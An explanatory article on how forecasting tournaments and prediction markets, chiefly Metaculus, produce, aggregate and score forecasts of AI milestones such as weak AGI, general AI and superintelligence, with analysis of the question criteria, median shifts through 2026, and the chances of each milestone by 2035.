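# Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets as a guide to AI milestones up to 2035

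## How a group forecast of a date is made, read and scored

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets combine many people's judgements about the future into one number. In a forecasting tournament, people or programs give probabilities for defined questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price is a rough probability. Most questions concern topics such as elections, wars and prices, but tournaments and markets also produce forecast dates for AI milestones. These include the first general AI (a system with broad human-level ability, though definitions vary between forecasts) and superintelligence (a system far better than humans at almost all intellectual work).

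One of the best-known sources of such dates is Metaculus, a website that the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started. Users enter their own probabilities instead of buying and selling as they would in a market. The site combines these into a "community prediction" and scores each user after the event. Written rules, called resolution criteria, determine whether and when the event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and says they are harder to write for events further in the future. If what happened is clear but the wording does not fit it, the staff can annul the question, and nobody receives a score.

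### Reading a date

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many dates. On Metaculus, a user draws this spread as a curve with sliders, and can combine up to five simpler curves to make a lopsided or two-humped one. The area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the event happens between them. Adding up the area from the left gives a rising line, the cumulative probability, which is more useful because it shows the chance that the event will have happened by any given day.

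A hypothetical forecast gives an AI milestone a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, a 50% chance before 2034 and a 75% chance before 2044. The median is 2034, and the middle half of the probability lies between 2030 and 2044. Someone who quotes only "2034" leaves out a one-in-four chance that the milestone comes before 2030 and an equal chance that it comes in 2044 or later.

These three points alone show only that the chance by the end of 2035 is between 50% and 75%. A straight line from the median to the 75% date gives 55%, because two of the ten years between them will have passed, adding about 5 of the 25 points. That is probably a little low. The probability rises by more than 6 points a year before the median and by an average of 2.5 a year after it, and the rate is unlikely to drop all at once, so the true figure probably lies between 55% and 62%. If a forecaster publishes only a median,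 the reader can tell only whether the chance by the end of 2035 is above or below 50%.

Some questions offer dates only up to a limit, with a single option for anything later. When Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, the scale ended on 29 March 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "later than that". For an AI milestone, that option covers both "very late" and "never". Other forecasters assume that the milestone will arrive eventually, or within the century. The overall probability is then their figure multiplied by the chance that the assumption holds. For example, if they give a 30% chance of arrival by 2035 assuming the milestone does arrive, and the chance that it ever arrives is 90%, the overall chance by 2035 is 27%.

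### Combining many forecasts

The simplest way to combine a crowd's probabilities is to take the median, which a few extreme answers cannot move far. Metaculus calculates its community prediction as a weighted median of each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. By default, it also withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so a forecast on a question open for twenty years can stand unchanged for two.

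The published number can therefore move when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the middle forecaster withdraws, the median drops to 50%. A jump in a published AI date may reflect news, or partly reflect who was still taking part.

Another approach gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Metaculus used a model that weighted and corrected each user's predictions, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the model was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary community prediction, with a Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108.

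A less obvious step is to push the combined forecast away from 50%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the method that worked best for their research team, the Good Judgment Project. The team converted each probability to odds, so 70% became 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. It then took the geometric mean of everyone's odds, giving less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had been accurate or had worked hard, and raised the result to a power estimated from the data. A power above 1 moves the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%.

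Raising the odds of an average forecast to a power corrects for evidence that the forecasters haven't shared. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who held all three pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, and get 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the three had merely read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right. The power is a compromise between these two cases. Squaring the odds, for instance, gives 84%. The same correction applies to language models for a different reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' probabilities are too close to 50%, with perhaps 60% where 85% would be right.

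Forecasters have to use questions with known answers to estimate how much to sharpen a group forecast. No such questions exist for general AI, so anyone who sharpens a forecast of its date has to use an amount estimated from other subjects.

Combining works because errors cancel. If each forecaster's date is off by about 10 years in a random direction, and the errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasters is off by only about 1 year, since the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Errors that everyone shares do not shrink. The general formula for the variance of the average is

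σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where σ is the typical individual error, n the number of people and ρ the correlation between their errors. With σ at 10 years and ρ at only 0.25, the error of the average never falls below 5 years, whether 100 people take part or 10,000. Metaculus makes the same reservation in words: individual biases balance out provided that the whole group does not lean the same way. To protect independence it hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the earliest answers do not anchor the rest, though later arrivals do see it.

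The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that the teams did significantly better in each of four years. Sharing information evidently helped more than the loss of independence hurt. A different worry with AI dates is that the people who choose to answer are alike before they share any information, which a larger group would not fix. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, warn that particular kinds of technologist may be overrepresented among the participants.

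### Scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because someone who knows only that a fifth of events of some kind happen, and answers 20% every time, is perfectly calibrated but has no insight into any particular case.

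The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Published scores may be on different scales, because the original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses the doubled scale to compare a forecaster who is 80% sure and right 80% of the time with one who is 93% sure and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the single scale the first scores 0.16 and the second about 0.065, because a calibrated forecaster gets a lower, and therefore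 better, score by being more confident.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. Its distinctive feature is its heavy penalty for confident mistakes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains less than 0.01 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

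Under both rules honesty is the best policy, which is not true of every rule one might think up. Suppose the score were simply the probability placed on the right answer. Metaculus works this through for the question whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while a false 5% earns 0.80, so the scheme pays people to exaggerate. Now take the Brier score and someone who believes 70% but announces q. The score to expect is

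0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term reaches its minimum of zero when q is 0.7. Reporting a probability above or below the true belief increases the expected error. The table gives both scores for the same person.

| Announced probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Brier expected (lower is better) | Logarithmic expected (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
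| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −1.39 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 90% can expect a Brier score no better than that of someone who always says 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the exaggerated forecast can expect a worse score than always saying 50%.

Metaculus scores a date forecast by taking the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date the event occurred. A tall, narrow curve scores very well if it is in the right place and very badly if it is not, though the site limits the loss by adding a small amount of probability across everyone's curve. If the event falls beyond the end of the scale, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to dates beyond that point.

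A question about whether a milestone will happen by a deadline, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Forecasters could exploit this by predicting a yes with near-certainty at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the question's whole planned life, counting each day after an early resolution as zero. As a result, someone who correctly predicted an early arrival may get a surprisingly small score.

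### Where superforecasters came from

Much of the confidence in these methods comes from a contest in forecasting world politics. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. The contest included more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Kokotajlo notes that most were about events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a sensible probability lay between 10% and 90%.

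The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won its forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts its advantage at 60% over the simple average of a control group and 40% over the other teams. These percentages appear to refer to reductions in Brier score. The project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The team estimated that better recruits, about an hour of training in probability, and work in teams or markets each added roughly 10%. Statistical treatment of the answers, including pushing them away from 50%, added 35% over plain averaging, so a good part of the project's advantage came from how the forecasts were combined and adjusted rather than from the forecasters' foresight.

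Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the following year. Tetlock and colleagues report that it did not, and that in their second year the superforecasters beat the accuracy targets IARPA had set for year four. Kokotajlo, drawing on Tetlock's later book, reports some slippage, with about 70% keeping their status from one year to the next. Both accounts can be true, because the group's average can hold up while some members drop out of the top 2%. Working in elite teams probably also helped keep the average up. According to Tetlock's figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, superforecaster teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

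These numbers come largely from the winning team's own leaders, but the skill looks real because the team competed against rivals on questions the sponsor chose. However, Kokotajlo observes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty, and that the tournament provides no direct evidence about events in advanced AI.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

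A forecast that general AI will arrive in 2034 will not have a Brier score for years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and add that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

Waiting to see whether general AI arrives by a given date provides only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, an enthusiast gives it 60%, and it does not arrive. The sceptic had given that outcome 80% and the enthusiast 40%, so the result favours the sceptic by two to one. A single toss that lands heads is equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than a fair coin. Tournaments address this problem by asking hundreds of questions, but general AI can arrive for the first time only once. Trust in a date in the 2030s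 therefore has to rest chiefly on how forecasts of nearer AI events turned out, and on whether the resolution criteria describe anything close to what the reader has in mind.

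## Metaculus's two questions on general AI

Metaculus has kept two questions about general AI open since 2020. The easier one concerns "weakly general AI" (weak AGI), and the harder one concerns general AI (AGI). For each, forecasters predict when one system will pass a particular list of tests, though articles often quote the answers as dates for AGI. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's question list gave a median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for AGI. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

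### The tests for weak AGI

The user Anthony, presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, opened the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), on 18 January 2020. The criteria, reprinted in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), require a single software system to pass four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical university-educated person.

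The hardest is probably the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass the kind of Turing test required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing Test*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the format. In each of four rounds, each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The 2018 bronze medallist, a chatbot called Mitsuku, did not come close to doing so. The post argues that this test is harder than the other three because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weakness can keep testing it.

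In 2023 the same author found that two minutes with an unpractised judge were usually enough to expose a chatbot. Language models have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. But somebody still has to run the test, and the Loebner contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then closed. A 2021 Metaculus question about when a program would win the contest's silver medal resolved as "ambiguous". For the weak AGI question, a test of the same type is enough. Metaculus's administrators have said they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a few minutes of casual chat would not qualify.

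The system must also hide that it is a machine. A commercial chatbot reveals this when it refuses a request that its makers forbid, or shows more knowledge than a person is likely to have. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, observed that someone who can give the exact population of Norway does not sound very human. A developer would probably have to adapt a model specially for the test, and has little commercial reason to do so.

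Two of the other tests resemble ordinary exams. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to. The system must get at least 90% right on a robust set of these, such as Winogrande. It must also match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant scoring 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics and 87.5% on Winogrande. The much stronger models of 2026 almost certainly clear both thresholds.

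For the SAT test, the original criteria require the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check this. Some later quotations of the criteria omit this limit, so Metaculus may have dropped it.

The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rare rewards make learning by trial and error slow. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Nobody appears to have published such a run by a general-purpose system that also meets the other criteria.

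All four results must come from one "unified" system, which should be able, for example, to explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game while it plays. The clause is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, but a developer could train one language model on exactly these four tasks, and the result would arguably be unified without being good at much else. Some people think that a system able to do four such different things would have to be fairly general. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the milestone because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause.

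### The tests for general AI

Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* opened on 23 August 2020. It also requires one unified system to pass four tests, but the standard is higher because each test only has to be passable by some humans, rather than by a typical graduate.

The Turing test now lasts two hours, and the participants can exchange images and audio files as well as text. The organisers must tell the judges to ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. The AI needs to pass only once, provided Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

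The second test is a physical task. Given a suitable robot and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. This requires controlling the robot well enough to handle a long sequence of small parts. Again, one demonstration is enough.

The other two thresholds are scores on published benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). One is an average of 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* preserves an older wording that also required at least 75% in every subject. That condition is missing from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, an archived copy dated 15 March 2026, so Metaculus has made the test slightly easier.

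The remaining benchmark is APPS, a collection of programming problems. The system must solve 90% of the problems at job-interview level, and only its first answer to each one counts. The criteria specify "strict" scoring, so a program must pass every check for a problem to earn any credit.

As of 2026, the MMLU threshold is the one AI systems have most clearly met. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 88.7%, and stronger models have since passed 90%. It is less certain whether systems have met the APPS threshold, because developers have largely stopped reporting results on that benchmark. GPT-4 scored only about 22%, but AI systems have since become much better at programming. A 2022 Metaculus question about the best scores on the easiest APPS problems closed in September 2025 and had not been resolved by June 2026. If enough of the benchmark's own checks are faulty, even a system that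 solves the problems correctly may be unable to score 90%.

No system appears to have publicly passed the two-hour Turing test or the assembly test under these rules. Without attempts, it is unclear how close current systems are, particularly on the Turing test. Assembling the model car is more likely to be a technical obstacle, because a system can write and program well but still control robotic hands poorly.

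### Who decides, and what date counts

A public demonstration can settle the weak AGI question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The older wording of the general AI question allows both routes and a third, in which a committee of the author and two experts can rule that a system qualifies even without a full demonstration.

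A company could therefore resolve either question just by making a claim that the people in charge believed, without anyone playing Montezuma's Revenge or building a model Ferrari. The date is thus partly a forecast of what companies will announce and how strictly a few people will read the rules. A company might announce early for publicity, or never make the claim.

The official date would be the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the decision came much later. If a committee ruled in 2028 that a system described in September 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be September 2026.

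### How the medians have moved

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in 2020 the Metaculus median was about 2070. This starting point is only approximate, because the article is a secondary source and does not specify which of the two questions the median comes from. Dated copies of the Metaculus pages, some archived by Longterm Wiki, provide a more reliable record from late 2024 onward. In the table, the range in brackets covers the middle half of the probability, and a dash means the copy lacks the figure.

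| Date of copy | Source | Weak AGI | General AI | General AI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TechBullion | – | about 2070 | below 50% |
| 22 Dec 2024 | Metaculus | – | Jan 2032 (Jul 2027 to Apr 2043) | 59% |
| 22 Feb 2025 | Metaculus | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | 68% |
| 18 Jul 2025 | Metaculus | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | – | – |
| 31 Aug 2025 | Metaculus | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | – | – |
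| 30 Oct 2025 | Anthony | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | 55% |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Longterm Wiki | – | Apr 2033 | above 50% |
| 20 Mar 2026 | Longterm Wiki | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | above 50% |
| 26 Jul 2026 | Metaculus | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | above 50% |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Metaculus | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | 72% |

If the 2020 figure is roughly right, the median date for general AI moved almost 40 years earlier in a little over four years. A good forecast can change a lot after big news, but its changes should not be predictable, because anyone who can foresee a revision should already have made it. A shift this large suggests that the 2020 forecasters badly underestimated the speed of progress, at least by the standards of later forecasters.

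The median moved earlier by 21 months between December 2024 and February 2025, then later by more than three years by October 2025. It moved earlier again over the following year, mostly between July and October 2026. Quoting only the February 2025 median would give a reader a quite different impression from quoting only the October 2025 one, though both medians lie well inside the middle half of every full forecast in the table.

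The median date for weak AGI kept moving later for most of the same period. From July 2025 to July 2026, it was always between 20 and 25 months ahead. A receding date is not necessarily a mistake. If the chance of arrival is a constant 3% or so each month, given that the milestone has not yet arrived, the median is always about two years ahead, just as someone waiting to roll a six can expect the same wait after ten failures as at the start.

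Some earlier forecasts look too early. According to the Manifold market on weak AGI, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the market opened, and the LessWrong post reports a 25% date of July 2024. Both dates passed without a resolution. This is mild evidence against the forecasters, because a 25% date should pass without the event three times in four, and a median date half the time. The two misses are also not independent, because they come from the same question.

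### The chance by the end of 2035

The latest 25%, 50% and 75% dates for general AI are 26 March 2028, 8 November 2030 and October 2036. The end of 2035 comes about 5.1 years after the median, and the 75% date about 5.9 years after it. With the probability spread evenly between those two dates, the chance by the end of 2035 is

50% + 25% × (5.1 ÷ 5.9) ≈ 72%.

The exact shape of the curve makes little difference here. The chance cannot exceed 75%, because the forecast does not reach that level until October 2036. A straight-line estimate gives about 72%, which is probably a little low, so the chance is between about 72% and 75%. The forecast also includes the possibility that general AI never arrives. The February 2025 copy, for example, gave a 1.7% chance that it would not arrive by 25 December 2199.

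The same calculation for earlier copies gives 59% in December 2024, 68% in February 2025 and 55% in October 2025. For most purposes this range is more useful than the movement in the median. Over two years the forecasters always put the chance that a system would meet the criteria by the end of 2035 above 50%, but never above 75%.

The forecast chance of weak AGI by the end of 2035 is above 75%, since it reaches that level in November 2029. The three published dates are not enough to calculate the exact figure. It is around 90% if the monthly chance declines slowly after 2029, but that slow decline is a guess.

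### A quarter of the probability in the past

The latest weak AGI forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival before 23 September 2026, yet the question was still open more than a month after that date.

Old forecasts are one likely cause. By default, a forecast is withdrawn after a tenth of the question's lifetime, but the weak AGI question runs from January 2020 to January 2200. A tenth of that is 18 years, so a forecast made in 2020 and never updated could still count until 2038. Giving newer forecasts more weight reduces the effect of old ones but does not remove it. The same list's question about when a government-scale project to build AGI will begin, which has far fewer participants, also has a 25% date in the past, 10 July 2026.

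A forecaster can also have a good reason to choose a past date. The official date is the day somebody first described the successful system, so anyone who thinks an existing model already qualifies should put some probability on dates before today. The median moved from August 2028 to September 2027 in three months, which suggests that at least some forecasters were active recently and that neglected forecasts are not the whole explanation. The published figures do not show how much each cause contributes.

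By 26 October 2026, about 27% of the probability in the weak AGI forecast was on dates that had already passed. If all of it came from forecasts that people had neglected to update, removing it and scaling up the remaining 73% would move the median from September 2027 to about November 2028, 14 months later. If it all reflects a real possibility that an existing system will qualify, the published median can stand. A cautious reader could treat the median as lying somewhere between the two dates.

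This problem affects the general AI forecast much less, because its 25% date is still well in the future. Even if a tenth of its probability were on dates that have already passed and had to be removed, the chance of general AI by the end of 2035 would fall only from 72% to 69%.

### Do the tests match the headline?

The main objection to both questions is that few people would define general AI by these tests. The tests are all short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to run a project for a month, notice its own mistakes or take over an office worker's job. A system could also fail them for reasons few people would care about. An AI that could do all the work people do at a computer would have enormous effects, but it would not count as general AI on Metaculus if it could not assemble a model car.

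The criteria can therefore make the date too early or too late, depending on what the reader wants to know. For a reader who wants to know when AI will be able to do most office work, the Turing and benchmark tests are probably too easy and the robot test is irrelevant. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give a 76% chance that the first system to satisfy the harder question will not deserve to be called AGI. The market is tiny and its creator will judge the outcome by opinion, so the figure shows that some traders doubt the criteria, but not how justified their doubt is.

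Metaculus first titled the easier question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* and later used the title "weakly general AI" for the same four tests. Anyone who quoted the early version as a forecast of AGI was therefore quoting a forecast of something Metaculus now treats as less than AGI.

Many forecasters may answer the question's title without thinking about the tests. If so, the median combines many private definitions of AGI, and nobody can say exactly what event it refers to. They may also forget that one system has to pass every test. If each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by a certain date, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In reality, one very capable model would help with several tests at once, so the chance would lie between 41% and 80%, but it could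 still be much lower than the chance for any one test.

Metaculus does not publish how many of its forecasters have the criteria in mind, but a narrower question provides a partial check. Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation, with AI experts as both the judges and the human participants. In October 2025 its median was 10 May 2029. That was about a year and a half after the median for weak AGI, which requires an easier Turing test, and four years before the median for general AI, which also requires a robot. One would expect this order from people who had read the criteria, but it is weak evidence that they had, because only 175 people answered the narrower question and the word "weakly" alone is enough to make people choose an earlier date for weak AGI.

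Supporters of such questions reply that a checkable substitute is better than an undefined word. "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the Turing test as defunct and calls for a new kind of machine intelligence test. If one person forecasts 2030 and another 2045, written criteria can help show whether they disagree about the speed of progress or only about what the word means, because each can say which test will take longest and why. Written criteria also make possible the definite answer needed to score the forecasts.

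This reply is strongest for comparing forecasts over time. The tests have stayed almost the same since 2020, apart from the dropped MMLU condition and perhaps the SAT limit, so most of the movement in the medians must come from changes in who is forecasting and what they believe about AI. Critics could never be sure of this if the questions used an undefined term.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the dates themselves. One of the tests refers to a contest that no longer exists, another uses a benchmark that developers rarely report, and a small committee may make the final decision. The questions are harder to check than they look, and the old tests will become harder to apply over time. The same problem affects forecasts that depend on them, including Metaculus's question about how many months will separate weak AGI from superintelligence, because that interval cannot be measured until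 somebody decides that weak AGI has arrived.

How well the Metaculus date predicts AI's ability to do office work depends partly on which of the general AI tests takes longest to pass. If it is the model car test, AI that can do most office work could arrive well before that date. If developers solve the robotics quickly, AI could pass all the tests while still struggling with jobs that take weeks. The single published median doesn't show which of these cases is more likely, so a planner would need separate forecasts for robotics and for long office tasks.

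## Dating superintelligence

Metaculus users forecast how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, so readers who want a calendar date must add this gap to the forecast date of weak AGI. On 26 October 2026, the median gap was 28.1 months, with an interquartile range of 8.45 to 117 months, based on 357 forecasters. Adding 28 months to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030. That is ten months before the site's median for general AI, which makes little sense if superintelligence is the harder milestone.

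### What would count as superintelligent

The Metaculus user casens opened the question about the gap, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), on 30 December 2021. Vasco Grilo quotes its definition in the discussion under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), his forum post offering a bet on the question. The AI must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each field. Examples include playing professional e-sports and physical sports, cooking and serving food, providing psychotherapy, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, creating original art, and designing software and AI.

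The AI may do all this through other systems it designs, such as a robot footballer and a separate robot surgeon. It also does not need every skill in advance if it could acquire any of them in less than seven days, with internet access and the resources that other AIs of the time have. The human standard is fixed at its 2021 level, so it will not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

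For each of four sets of copies, the table adds the median gap to the median date for weak AGI. The general AI column gives the site's separate forecast from about the same time, if a copy includes it.

| Date of copies | Source | Weak AGI | Gap in months (middle half) | Forecasters on the gap | Weak AGI plus gap | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | casens; Metaculus | Oct 2027 | 42.2 (12.1 to 142) | 283 | Apr 2031 | Jul 2032 |
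| Jul 2025 | Metaculus | May 2027 | 29.9 (8.2 to 120) | 320 | Nov 2029 | – |
| Late Oct 2025 | casens; Metaculus | Sep 2027 | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) | 332 | Jun 2030 | Jun 2033 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Metaculus | Sep 2027 | 28.1 (8.5 to 117) | 357 | Jan 2030 | Nov 2030 |

Wherever both dates are available, the forecast arrival date for superintelligence seems to be earlier than the one for general AI. The gap was 15 months in late 2024, three years in October 2025 and ten months in October 2026. Because the mismatch has lasted two years, it is unlikely to be a temporary fluctuation.

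### Robots, crowds and old forecasts

The robotics requirement in Metaculus's definition of general AI could explain the mismatch only if many forecasters pictured a purely digital superintelligence and ignored the criteria for superintelligence. Metaculus requires a general AI to assemble a model car, so a superintelligence that existed only as software might arrive first. But the definition of superintelligence also covers physical work, and a system that could learn professional football within a week could presumably learn to assemble a model kit.

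The gap question also has a different crowd, with roughly a fifth as many forecasters as each of the other two questions. People who choose to forecast the step from AGI to superintelligence may be the ones who find a quick step plausible. Comparing the answers of people who forecast all three questions would test this, but Metaculus does not publish that comparison.

Old forecasts could also contribute to the mismatch. The gap question is due to stay open for 128 years, so under the site's default rule a forecast from 2021 would count until 2034 unless its author changed it. The more serious problem is that part of the weak AGI forecast falls on dates that have already passed. Without that part, the weak AGI median would be about November 2028. Adding 28 months gives March 2031, four months after the general AI median. Neglected forecasts could therefore account for the whole mismatch in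 October 2026. They cannot explain the much larger mismatch a year earlier, when less of the weak AGI forecast was outdated because its 25% date, April 2026, was still almost six months away.

### Why medians do not add

Adding the two forecasts is the bigger problem. Both have a much longer tail on the late side than on the early side, and a long delay at either stage is enough to make superintelligence late.

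A small illustration shows the effect. Suppose that weak AGI arrives 0, 1 or 3 years after September 2026 and that the gap is then 0.7, 2.3 or 9.8 years. These values are close to the published 25%, 50% and 75% points. Suppose also that the three values in each set are equally likely, and that the two delays are independent. There are nine possible totals, in years after September 2026:

| Weak AGI arrives after | Gap of 0.7 years | Gap of 2.3 years | Gap of 9.8 years |
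|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.7 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 3 years | 3.7 | 5.3 | 12.8 |

Adding the two medians gives 3.3 years, but the median of the nine totals is 3.7 years. Six of the nine totals, or 67%, fall before the end of 2035.

Using only three values per forecast understates the effect because it leaves out the longest delays. Forecasters give a 25% chance that the gap will exceed 9.8 years, and in July 2025 they gave about a 12% chance that it would exceed 50 years. A rough calculation that draws smooth curves through the published points and assumes a 10% chance that weak AGI comes after 2035 gives a median total of about 5.5 years. That puts superintelligence in early 2032, more than a year after the median for general AI, which removes the contradiction. The same method gives about mid-2033 for the October 2025 figures, level with the general AI median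 at the time. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from adding medians, and January 2030 is a poor summary of what the forecasters believe.

Using the smooth curves still means assuming that the two delays are independent. If they were perfectly linked, so that a later weak AGI always meant a correspondingly longer gap after it, the medians would add exactly and January 2030 would be right. But a later weak AGI could also mean a shorter gap. If weak AGI is late only because nobody has organised its Turing test, AI will have kept improving in the meantime, and the remaining gap could be very short.

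The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 depends less on these assumptions than the median does. It is about 63% with independent delays and about 66% with perfectly linked ones. Removing the outdated part of the weak AGI forecast lowers the 63% to about 59%. The Metaculus figures therefore suggest a chance of around 60% to 65%, compared with 72% for general AI. These figures imply that if general AI arrives by the end of 2035, superintelligence will very probably arrive by then too, but this is a strong claim to base on 357 people's forecasts of the gap.

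### The question about an oracle

An oracle is an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. Matthew Barnett opened a Metaculus question on the wait for a superintelligent oracle, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), more than a year before the broader question on general superintelligence appeared. The median forecast on Barnett's question rose from 19.7 months in late 2024, with 231 forecasters, to 22.4 months by late October 2025, with 240. Over the same period, the expected wait for general superintelligence fell from about 42 months to 33, so forecasters came to expect a shorter interval between a superintelligent oracle and general superintelligence.

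Most forecasters expect the oracle first. In September 2024, 149 people gave a median chance of 77% on another Metaculus question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* This fits the shorter median for the oracle. The view is reasonable because answering questions requires no robots.

The later parts of the two forecasts are less consistent with each other. In October 2025 the 75% point was 159 months for the oracle but only 135 months for general superintelligence. An AI that can do everything can also answer questions, so if it counts as an oracle, the oracle's 75% point should not be the later one. This two-year discrepancy shows how rough the upper ends of these forecasts are and supports the suspicion that different groups are answering related questions.

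### What the length of the gap depends on

Some people expect a far shorter gap, as in the online post *Time from AGI to superintelligence is probably less than 1 year*. If the post uses "AGI" to mean AI that is already as good as human professionals, its forecast differs less from Metaculus's than it seems to, because Metaculus measures the gap from weak AGI, a much lower standard.

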